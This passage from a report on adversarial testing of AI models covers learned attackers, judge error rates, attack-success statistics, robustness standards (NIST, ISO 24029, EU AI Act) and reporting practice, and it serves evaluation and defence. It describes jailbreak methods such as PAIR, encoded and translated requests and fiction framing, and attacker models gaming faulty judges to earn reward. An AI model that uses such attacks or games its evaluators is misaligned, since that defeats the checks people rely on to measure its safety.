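The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the team used different judges. A language model with a checklist judged the familiar goals, while detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged the new ones, mostly by checking the text for fixed patterns. On some new goals, every attacker scored zero because the generated instructions had drifted away from what the detector checks for. The 29.35% figure may therefore understate how well the attacker generalises.

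The trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks, whereas Tava found that variety fell as success rose. The difference is probably due to the different examples and disguises in the instructions, which push the attacker towards a new approach each time. Rewarding variety improved both success and variety in some runs, but made training unstable and ruined others.

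### How attackers exploit a faulty judge

An attacker receives a reward when the judge reports a failure, whether or not the target failed. It may therefore learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as a search can exploit flaws in a simulator.

Wallace and colleagues saw this happen with models related to GPT-Red. In one case, the defender's rules banned emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program would have counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The team says its attackers commonly used such ambiguous cases. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an early attacker directly against a single garak detector, it typically wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. They found few cases of such exploitation with the varied checklists.

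Judges can also miss real failures. A detector that looks for particular words will miss a harmful reply that uses different ones. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold so it flags more replies, then having people or other classifiers check them. This helps catch missed failures, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from learning to produce false alarms.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

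If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the measured failure rate. Let *p* be the true share of replies that are failures, *t* the share of real failures that the judge flags (the true-positive rate), and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it flags by mistake (the false-positive rate). The judge then flags a share

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

of all replies. Solving for *p* gives

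p = (q − f) / (t − f).

If the judge flags 12% of replies and has a false-positive rate of 5% and a true-positive rate of 90%, the corrected failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 82 are real failures, and the judge flags 74 of them. It also flags 46 of the 918 acceptable replies, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false.

The correction matters most when failures are rare. The judge in the Perez experiment flagged 3.7% of replies to the simple list of questions. If its false-positive rate had been 3% and its true-positive rate 90%, the actual failure rate would have been 0.8%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the formula would give a negative number, a clear sign that the assumed error rates are wrong. An overall accuracy figure, such as the 89% Wei and colleagues report for their detector, isn't enough for this calculation because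 it combines the two kinds of error.

The formula assumes that *t* and *f* are the same in the test as when they were measured, but a trained attacker can change them. Suppose the judge has a measured false-positive rate of 5% on ordinary replies, and the attacker then learns to produce acceptable replies that the judge flags 34% of the time. If 10% of the replies are real failures and the judge flags 90% of those, it flags about 40% of all replies (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.34). With *f* still set to 5%, the formula gives a failure rate of about 41%, which is four times the true rate and slightly worse than the uncorrected 40%.

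An attacker could also find failures that the judge usually misses, which would make the corrected rate too low. Training the attacker on the judge's verdicts should make this less likely, because a missed failure earns no reward.

The tester can correct for this by measuring the judge's error rates again after the attacker has finished training, using a random sample of the final replies that people have labeled, including some the judge didn't flag. If the attacker trains further, the sample is out of date. Using different judges for training and the final test also helps, as long as they don't make the same mistakes. Tava used the same judge for training and the final test, with no human check, so some of the attacker's apparent progress may have come from that judge's biases.

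### Attack success is not a failure rate

Even with a perfect judge, attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. At the end of Tava's training, the attackers' first attempt worked on 58% to 81% of the requests, depending on the run. With eight attempts per request against the same target, the same attackers succeeded at least once on every request.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

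1 − (1 − s)^k.

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and at that rate 1,000 independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a blocked attack may fail every time and an attacker can learn from each result, but a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail.

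Searching for attacks can take a lot of computation. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it used over 700,000 A100 graphics-processor hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. A single A100 would need about 80 years to run that search.

As in the aircraft and Go tests, the inputs also differ from those in ordinary use. Importance sampling corrects for this in traffic simulations, but here it would require knowing how likely ordinary users are to write each attack, and nobody knows that for carefully optimised text. The 3.7% from Perez's simplest method is closer to a failure rate because the method didn't steer the questions towards failure. However, it is the rate for questions that Gopher tends to write, which may not resemble what people ask.

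### Finding failures and estimating performance together

A tester often wants to know both where a model fails and how often. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, use one statistical model for both purposes. Let f(x) be 1 if the target fails on question *x* and 0 if it succeeds, and let p(x) describe how often *x* comes up in the test. ProEval, developed at Google DeepMind, estimates

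S = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx and X = { x : f(x) ≥ λ }.

*S* is the average failure rate. *X* is the set of questions on which the target fails, and λ is the threshold for counting a failure.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. It gives every question, tested or not, a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ. ProEval builds it from other models' past results, which show what questions models tend to fail together. If models that fail question 12 usually fail question 80 too, the target's failure on question 12 raises the prediction for question 80.

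To estimate *S*, ProEval tests the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about the average. To find failures, it tests the most uncertain question among those where μ + βσ is at least λ. Raising β allows questions with a lower μ to qualify if their σ is large enough. Suppose β is 1 and λ is 0.5. A question with μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1 qualifies, and so does one with μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, since both add up to 0.7. ProEval tests the second because its σ is larger, so testing it gives more information. A question with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 doesn't qualify, since the sum is only 0.3.

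The estimate of *S* averages the predictions for the whole benchmark, not just the results on the questions tested, so a search can concentrate on hard questions without skewing the estimate, provided the predictions are good.

On four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to get within one percentage point of the true failure rate. ProEval often needed only one or two questions because other models' results already provided so much information. It can do badly without those results. On DICES, a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, two versions of ProEval without earlier results for the benchmark missed the true rate by about 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for random sampling.

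ProEval can also give likely failures to a language model as examples and have it write new, harder questions. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 27.7% of the questions written this way, compared with 7.3% of those written without guidance. Assigning a topic to each new question, to keep the set varied, raised the failure rate to 31.3%. On questions that require several steps of general knowledge, adding topics lowered the failure rate from 40.3% to 26.0%, below the 30.3% for unguided questions, although the questions with topics were more varied.

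Gemini 3 Pro acted as the judge and supplied the answers to the new questions. Huang and colleagues checked 80 of these answers by hand and found that 8 were wrong. In 5 of those cases, the target gave the same wrong answer, so the test missed a failure. In one case, the target answered correctly, though with flawed reasoning, and the test wrongly counted a failure. The team concludes that its reported failure rates are lower bounds. More of the errors hid failures than added false ones, but eight cases are too few to establish this.

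Even a good estimate of *S* describes performance only on a benchmark. To measure the failure rate in ordinary use, a tester would need a sample of real user requests.

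## What standards and laws ask of robustness tests

A developer who tests a model with an attacker chooses how strong the attacker is, how long it searches and how many failures are acceptable. If every developer chooses differently, a buyer or regulator can't compare the results. Technical standards exist to solve this kind of problem. They are documents that experts agree on and a recognised body approves. Following them is usually voluntary, but a law or contract can require it.

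### The 2019 plan and two responses

In February 2019, a US executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan how federal agencies should help write AI standards. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) called for testing methods, metrics and shared test environments. Some standards for performance testing already existed, but those for safety, security and explainability were still at an early stage, and NIST wanted more research to give them a technical basis. It warned that a standard written too early may not fit the technology, and one written too late may fail because companies have already settled on something else.

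An appendix to the plan listed tools that people had suggested to NIST. They included two software libraries for running attacks (IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans), a program for certifying networks called CROWN, and the robustness score CLEVER. Goodfellow had shown a year earlier that CLEVER could overestimate robustness, so a standard built around it in 2019 would have been premature.

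Two groups had sent NIST their views a few months before. *RFI* (2019), by the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, the Future of Life Institute and other partners, proposed "adversarially robust training certificates". A developer would follow a specified procedure to train a model against deliberately difficult inputs, and run tests that give a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee would come with a standard certificate for the whole process. The partners also argued that companies would underinvest in safety standards without government help, because customers and insurers mostly reward standards connected with sales.

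A proof covers only the set of changes specified in it, so the partners were too optimistic in hoping that such a certificate would support using models in situations far from their training data.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, was more cautious. Its *RFI on Standards for Reliable, Robust, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described standards as the last step of a long process. Researchers first had to work out how AI systems fail, how to measure the likelihood of failure, and how to check a system in the laboratory before anyone relies on it. CSET wanted NIST to build a national testbed for this research, with data and code, some of it not public.

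Later results mostly support CSET. In 2020, Tramèr's team got around all thirteen defences it examined, even though nearly all the designers had already tried to attack their own work. Certificates based on the designers' tests would have been wrong. But adversarial training, which is close to what the Oxford group had in mind, has held up better than most other defences.

NIST has since released Dioptra, free software that runs attacks and defences on a model and records each experiment so others can repeat it. Testers run it on their own computers, so it is more limited than the shared platform CSET proposed.

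### The ISO series on neural networks

The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. For a European project on safety-critical AI, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 886 standards and drafts from five committees in *Review of EU and international standards*. They kept 28 published standards as relevant and chose two for detailed study, both from the 24029 series.

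Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives background on existing methods. European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has some property. ISO (2023) gives criteria for four properties:

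- **Stability:** the output stays the same under a specified change. A stop sign is still classified as a stop sign when the image gets up to 10% darker.
- **Sensitivity:** the output may change, but only within a limit. An estimate of the distance to the next car may shift by at most half a metre.
- **Relevance:** the parts of the input that influenced the output are acceptable ones. A person might check that a classifier identified a husky by the dog and not by the snow.
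- **Reachability:** a system that acts repeatedly can or can't end up in certain states, such as two aircraft flying too close together.

Someone has to define the expected behaviour precisely before a proof can start. This is easy for changes in brightness but very hard for a requirement such as "recognise any legible 7".

Part 3 of ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (draft, 2025) covers statistical methods, which would include most of the tests described in earlier sections. ISO closed the vote on the draft on 28 April 2026, and its catalogue still listed Part 3 as under development in June.

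### What the draft on statistical methods requires

Under the draft, before the assessment, an organisation must first describe the system's domain (the inputs it is for) and the changes it should withstand, then set a threshold for acceptable results and justify it in writing. Testers should consider each kind of change, such as fog or low light for a camera, separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations.

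Testing continues once the system is in use. If engineers move the network to different hardware or store its numbers less precisely, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. The organisation must collect fresh data from ordinary use and repeat the test, more often when the risk is higher.

ISO gives three main ways to decide whether a system passes. The first looks at how far performance drops:

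(accuracy on ordinary inputs) − (accuracy on changed inputs) < threshold.

The second measures the share of individual tests that the system fails. A tester might add typing errors to 1,000 sentences and count how often the system's answer changes.

The third estimates the probability that a random change makes the system fail and compares it with a critical probability chosen in advance. If failures are very rare, plain sampling takes too long, so ISO suggests methods such as multi-level splitting. The tester divides the path to a failure into levels, each closer to a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of random changes reach the first level, 10% of variations on those reach the second, and so on up to the sixth level, which is failure. The failure probability is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 samples per level, this takes about 6,000 runs, whereas plain sampling would need a million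 on average to find one failure.

Passing the third kind of test is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small digit-recognition network on every image, but the same network would have had an excellent score on a test with random noise.

ISO is more careful in the draft with another difficult measure, a method much like CLEVER. It advises using the scores only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. Gradient masking could still distort the comparison.

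ISO's suggestion to treat low entropy in a model's predictions as a sign of robustness is weaker. Entropy measures uncertainty. For two possible answers, it is 1 bit when the model gives each a probability of 50% and about 0.08 bits when it gives one of them 99%. By this measure, KataGo would look very robust in most of the games it lost to the ring attack. Many attacks search for inputs on which a model is both confident and wrong.

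In the draft, ISO is also cautious about using statistical methods to test systems that act repeatedly. Sampling can miss the sequence of actions that leads to a failure, and ISO says the probability of the missed sequences is difficult to estimate. It therefore recommends these methods only when the system has few enough possible outputs and the tester runs enough sequences. The aircraft and traffic adversaries were built to find sequences that lead to failure, but the draft doesn't discuss training an adversary to do this.

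The ISO draft would still allow a learned generator. It permits testers to create data automatically and mentions using another AI system to alter sentences. Testers must document any tool or algorithm they used to select, generate or change the test data. In tests that compare pairs of inputs, the two should differ only in the feature under test. This is the closest the draft comes to requiring a validity check, but it has no procedure for checking whether an image meant to be a 5 has become an 8, which happened often in the studies with human raters.

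### NIST's terminology and its view of defences

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their terminology for NIST so that other standards could build on it. It is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, because the acceptable level depends on the application. They are fairly pessimistic about defences, noting, for example, that detecting adversarial examples has proved about as hard as classifying them correctly.

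They consider adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing to have proved resilient. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, a proof guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter it. The guarantee usually covers only some of the test inputs. Smoothing and adversarial training both tend to make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

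This loss of accuracy makes it hard to rank defences. Suppose one model correctly classifies 94% of ordinary images and 60% of attacked ones, while another correctly classifies 90% and 66%. Neither is better on both, so the choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage each kind of error would do. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together. They add that papers often make different assumptions about the attacker, so their results can't be compared.

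Vassilev and colleagues describe learned attackers more directly than the other documents considered here do. They cover the arrangement of attacker, target and judge models that Perez and colleagues used, but they present it as an attack technique and don't explain how a tester should run it, how long to train the attacker or how to check the judge.

They do warn that tests may miss weaknesses "accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". They also note that recent black-box attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An evaluation that stops after 100 queries could therefore miss attacks that an outsider can easily carry out.

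Real attackers may also use much cruder methods than researchers. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages from their appearance. Among 4,600 pages the system marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. A robustness test limited to tiny pixel changes would not cover these attacks.

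On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title that focuses on attacks on AI agents. It replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and is open for comments until 18 December.

### NIST's proposed standard on testing

NIST is also drafting a standard on testing and evaluation. It calls the text a "zero draft" because it will hand it to the US committee that works with ISO, and that committee may then propose it as an international standard. After that, NIST will have no more influence over it than any other contributor.

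Only an outline of the standard, NIST's *Outline* (2025), is public so far. Much of it concerns terms that people often confuse. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing, which measures something with a fixed, repeatable procedure, is one way to do either. For example, a road-sign classifier could pass verification by meeting an agreed error limit under small pixel changes, then fail validation because it misreads signs in heavy rain where the customer drives.

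The outline leaves out detailed recommendations on methods because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. It proposes that a test report should explain what the testers could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their main choices. NIST also complains that people in AI use the term "red teaming" inconsistently, but the outline gives no rules for red teaming.

At the end of July 2026, more than a year after announcing the project, NIST still had only the outline for this standard, although it had published a full draft of a companion document on describing models and data sets to the public. Dunietz reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that the agency is turning its outlines into concrete text.

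In August, NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. This flexibility helps a company test its own product, but it makes comparisons between companies harder.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use.

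The article treats robustness and cybersecurity separately. Under robustness, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. Under cybersecurity, it must resist people who try to exploit its weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Machine-learning researchers usually count resistance to adversarial examples as robustness, and so does ISO's draft. The result of a single adversarial test could therefore belong under cybersecurity in the article and under robustness in ISO's draft.

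Article 15 is too vague for a tester to work from directly. It doesn't quantify "appropriate" or describe the attacker that a system must withstand. "As resilient as possible" sets no clear limit either, because a developer can nearly always make a model somewhat more robust by spending more or accepting lower accuracy.

Defenders of such wording usually argue that a law should state the aim and leave the technical details to documents that experts can update more easily. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. This is close to ISO's approach and has the same weakness, because the developer chooses the threshold.

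Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, the committee responsible is CEN-CENELEC's joint committee on AI, which has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries.

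The standards have taken longer than planned. Article 15 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules would then apply no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty took effect in August 2025. It would cover work like OpenAI's with GPT-Red, but it doesn't require a trained attacker or a particular amount of searching.

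### Who chooses the attack

The documents differ in how much they leave to the developer:

| Document | Learned attackers | Pass mark | Search budget | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO, draft Part 3 | Another AI system may generate tests | Set by the organisation in advance | None | Must record the domain, thresholds and data methods |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Describes attacker, target and judge models | None | None | None |
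| NIST, outline | Mentions red teaming only as a term | None | None | Suggests topics, with no fixed form |
| EU AI Act | Requires adversarial testing of some models, by any method | Set by the developer in advance | None | Lists required contents, including metrics and signed test reports |

Standards can reasonably leave the pass mark open, because a classifier that sorts holiday photographs can be allowed to fail far more often than one that reads road signs. Setting the threshold before testing prevents a developer from lowering it after seeing the results.

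The missing search budget is a more serious problem because it lets a developer meet a strict threshold by using a weak attack. ISO's draft suggests several methods for measuring adversarial robustness, including the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many. It doesn't require projected gradient descent, the stronger of the two, or set a number of steps.

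The digit network from the MNIST contest shows how much this matters. It classified about 98.5% of unaltered digits correctly. Suppose its developer had decided in advance that an attack may reduce accuracy by at most 5 percentage points:

| Attack | Accuracy left | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.36% | 2.2 points | Pass |
| 100 gradient steps | 92.52% | 6.0 points | Fail |
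| Best attack by 2021 | 88.00% | 10.5 points | Fail |

Every row uses the same network, permitted changes and threshold. A developer could choose the first attack, document everything the draft requires and correctly report that the network passed.

A standard could close this gap by naming a minimum attack, but designers would then tune their defences to that attack. An ISO standard could avoid that tuning by adopting RobustBench's rule of lowering a model's score whenever someone finds a stronger attack. It wouldn't need a universal pass mark. The rule would be harder to apply to a private model that outsiders can't attack, so a regulator would have to arrange access for independent testers or do the testing itself.

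## What a report of an adversarial test should contain

No standard yet sets how hard a tester must search, so readers have to judge the effort from the report. There is little official guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a guide to good evaluation practice that leaves out red teaming. Most of the advice comes from researchers, chiefly *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for people who test defences. The paper warns against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

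The table shows a report on an invented test of a traffic-sign classifier. The testers trained a generator to fool the classifier, stopped the training, and then independently sampled 2,000 images from it.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Model and intended use | Version 3.2, for reading signs from a car's front camera by day; 98.9% correct on ordinary photographs |
| Allowed inputs and changes | Signs with stickers, shadows or faded paint that a driver could still read |
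| Attacker's access | The classifier's score for each kind of sign, but not its weights |
| Generator | A diffusion model, version 1.4, first trained on 60,000 German road photographs |
| Evaluator | Majority vote of three people; in a check, they wrongly accepted 1 of 100 unreadable signs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 readable ones |
| Search budget | 500,000 queries to train the generator, then 2,000 test images |
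| Random seeds | Three training runs, with seeds listed; main results from the first run, as decided in advance |
| All attempts | All 2,000 images and answers, plus the results of the other two runs |
| Failures by kind | 180 valid failures: 150 with stickers, 20 with shadows, 10 with faded paint |
| Not tested | Night, rain, snow, foreign signs and video |

### The model, the inputs and the attacker

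Testers should name the exact version of the model they tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which proposes a checklist for reporting AI evaluations, notes that language models often change within weeks, which makes results hard to reproduce. Testers should also report the settings, because these can affect the results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues varied Llama 2 models' temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Temperature had little effect on the success of a single attempt, except at the highest values, but it had a large effect on the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

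The intended use determines what to test. A spam filter may only have to withstand attackers who can't inspect it, while the makers of a self-driving car may want to know how badly its vision system could fail under the worst possible conditions. The report should also give the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defence can lower it.

A report should state which inputs were allowed, because otherwise no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. Those inputs also have to match what the test is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study of language models that reported attack success rates above 80% for forbidden political requests. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so many of the answers counted as successful attacks may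 have been perfectly good.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out from queries, such as random noise drawn afresh for each image. Secretly adding the same set of numbers to every output doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker can find the numbers by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

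### The generator and the evaluator

A generator's settings can change the result as much as the choice of generator. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine settings of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. On Mistral-7B, the best setting worked on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but 88% of requests succeeded under at least one setting. They also tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a code and then sends the request in it. The best setting worked on 81% of requests and the average was 15.9%, but all 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting.

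Maple and colleagues want testers to report all three figures, which would stop a tester from presenting the best setting as typical. However, the average falls if the tester includes settings that were never likely to work. For the combined figure, the attacker gets 36 attempts at each request instead of one, so part of the increase may come from repeated attempts rather than from the variety of settings. Running the best setting 36 times would help to separate the two effects.

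A new generator needs testing too, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests trying it on a model known to be weak. If the generator finds nothing there, its failure to fool a better model is little evidence that the better model is robust. The report should also state whether the developer trained the target on images from the same generator.

The choice of evaluator can overturn a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three language models. One attack translated requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model judged whether the replies were specific and convincing. For one target, 31 of the 50 replies examined had only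 translated the request back into English. The language-model judge looks much more sensible, but nobody had measured its error rates, so the 2.7% isn't reliable either.

An evaluator that rarely makes mistakes can still report many false successes when an attacker has many attempts. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. If an attacker makes 50 attempts per request and every reply is harmless, the evaluator will report at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. Testers should therefore measure the evaluator's errors on the whole procedure, including any step that picks the best of several replies.

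### The record of the search

To describe a search budget, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the rule for stopping and separate counts of calls to other models, gradient computations and calls to the evaluator, in addition to queries to the target. Testers can check whether a search was long enough by doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the search was too short. If the rate doesn't change, that is encouraging but can mislead, as it would have with the adversary that beat KataGo.

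A report should list the random seeds so that another team can regenerate the same images. Repeating the whole test, including the generator's training, with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. Drawing more images from one trained generator doesn't replace this, because they all depend on the same training run.

Testers should include the attempts that did not fool the model, along with crashed runs and abandoned settings. Otherwise readers can't tell whether 180 errors came from 2,000 images or 200,000. If testers run several attacks, they should also record each attack's result on each image, so that readers can work out the combined success rate. For example, if one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 3 of ten and another on images 4 and 5, the combined rate is 50%, while the separate rates are 30% and 20%.

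A generator can raise a raw count of failures by producing the same kind repeatedly. Wei and colleagues therefore also rated the 47 failures they found in GPT-OSS-20B by severity and novelty, classing 21 as highly severe and 12 as new patterns of attack. In the traffic-sign report, 150 of the 180 failures involve stickers and may stem from one weakness. The failures also differ in severity, since misreading a stop sign is far worse than misreading a parking sign. Results can look better or worse depending on how testers group them, and the ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard requires a justification for any such grouping.

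Readers can easily mistake silence about an untested condition for a good result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, deals with this by asking developers to state whether they met certain conditions. Developers can satisfy such an item by answering "no", but not by leaving it out. In a report on the traffic-sign classifier, a line reading "night: not tested" would make the gap similarly explicit.

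### From 240 errors to a failure share

In the invented test, the classifier gave the wrong answer on 240 of 2,000 images, a raw error rate of 12.0%. The raters checked all 240 and found 180 were valid, meaning a driver could still read the intended sign. The studies of generated digits and photographs show why this check is necessary.

Dividing 180 by 2,000 gives 9.0%, but that still counts invalid images among the classifier's successes. The raters therefore checked a random sample of 200 from the other 1,760 images. They found 184 valid, or 92%, which suggests about 1,619 valid images among the 1,760. The failure share among valid images is then

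180 / (180 + 1,619) = 10.0%.

Another 2,000 images from the same generator would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the size of this chance variation. The method for calculating it produces a range that contains the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share *p* measured on *n* independent images, the range is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With *p* = 0.100 and *n* = 1,799, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.6% to 11.4%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 200 barely changes the interval. The calculation treats the raters' verdicts as correct, which is a fair approximation because their error rates are low.

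The interval would be too narrow if the images weren't independent. Suppose the generator had made 20 versions of each of 100 photographs. In the extreme case where all versions of a photograph fail or pass together, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the interval would be about 4% to 16%.

The interval also leaves out variation between training runs of the generator. If the other two runs gave 7.4% and 13.1%, both would lie outside the interval, and readers would need all three figures. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation warns that common analyses can rely on hidden assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

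Neither 12.0% nor 10.0% predicts how often the classifier will err on the road. Suppose half of the valid generated images have stickers, compared with 0.5% of real signs. The classifier failed on 150 of about 900 images with stickers (16.7%) and 30 of about 900 without them (3.3%). Adjusting for how rare stickers are gives

0.005 × 16.7% + 0.995 × 3.3% = 3.4%.

The generator learned to put stickers and shadows where they confuse the classifier, so even 3.4% isn't the error rate to expect on the road. A car's camera also records each sign in many video frames, so the car may recover from one wrong answer.

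### What zero failures can establish

To estimate errors on the road, the company needs photographs of signs from ordinary drives. Suppose it draws 2,000 of them independently and the classifier reads every one correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^2000. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% solves

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0015.

The company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such photographs is below about 0.15%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so if a large number *n* of independent draws produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The rule wouldn't hold for 2,000 video frames showing only 20 signs, because frames of the same sign aren't independent.

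The limit is still weak evidence about very rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. If none fails, the rule of three puts the limit at 3 in a million, which is 3,000 times the true rate.

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search, in which each test depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a search starts from a faded stop sign and makes 2,000 small adjustments to the fading without trying a sticker. If stickers fool the classifier every time and appear on 0.5% of real signs, the true failure rate is at least 0.5%. But the search finds no failures, so the rule would wrongly put the rate below 0.15%.

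*CART* (2026) presents an adaptive tester for language models and describes a real run of 99 rounds. The first 12 rounds found no failures, and the first sign of one came in round 13. The tester then aimed 58 of the remaining 87 rounds at the two weakest of its 12 risk categories. The share of rounds with a failure would therefore depend largely on which categories the tester targeted.

Freezing a generator and drawing new images independently makes the rule valid again, but only for images from that generator.

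### Comparing two models fairly

Comparing attacks by success rate is misleading when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from choosing among 392 replies per request, and the 31% came from a single reply. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 would be 98%.

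Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks reverse when they changed how many attempts each was allowed. An attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in science fiction by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts and the science-fiction attack had one. When both had up to five, the science-fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the change.

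Equal budgets are therefore necessary for comparing models as well as attacks. The generator needs the same care. If testers train it against model A and then run its images on model B, A will probably look worse simply because the generator learned A's weaknesses. Here is an invented comparison of two sign classifiers:

| Source of the images | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Generator trained against A | 10% | 4% |
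| Generator trained against B | 5% | 14% |
| Generator trained against a third model | 6% | 7% |

Comparing A's 10% with B's 14% is fairer than using the first row alone, because each model is then tested with a generator trained afresh against it. The first row alone suggests that B is much more robust. These two generators should start from the same version and have the same training data, query limit and number of repeated runs.

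Training a new generator against each model introduces chance differences, so testers should also run both models on a shared set of transferred tests, as in the last row. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks and attacks, because results mean little if one defence faces a stronger attack. However, it excludes attackers that adapt over several turns, so it can't show how a defence would hold up against someone who had studied it. In the invented example, the models differ little on the shared images, but the results from the new generators suggest that B is easier to break for an attacker who can practise on it.

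The evaluator must also be equally good at judging both models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true failure rate of 50%. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, it reports a failure rate of about 60% for one and 46% for the other. Testers should therefore measure the judge's false alarms and missed failures separately for each model.

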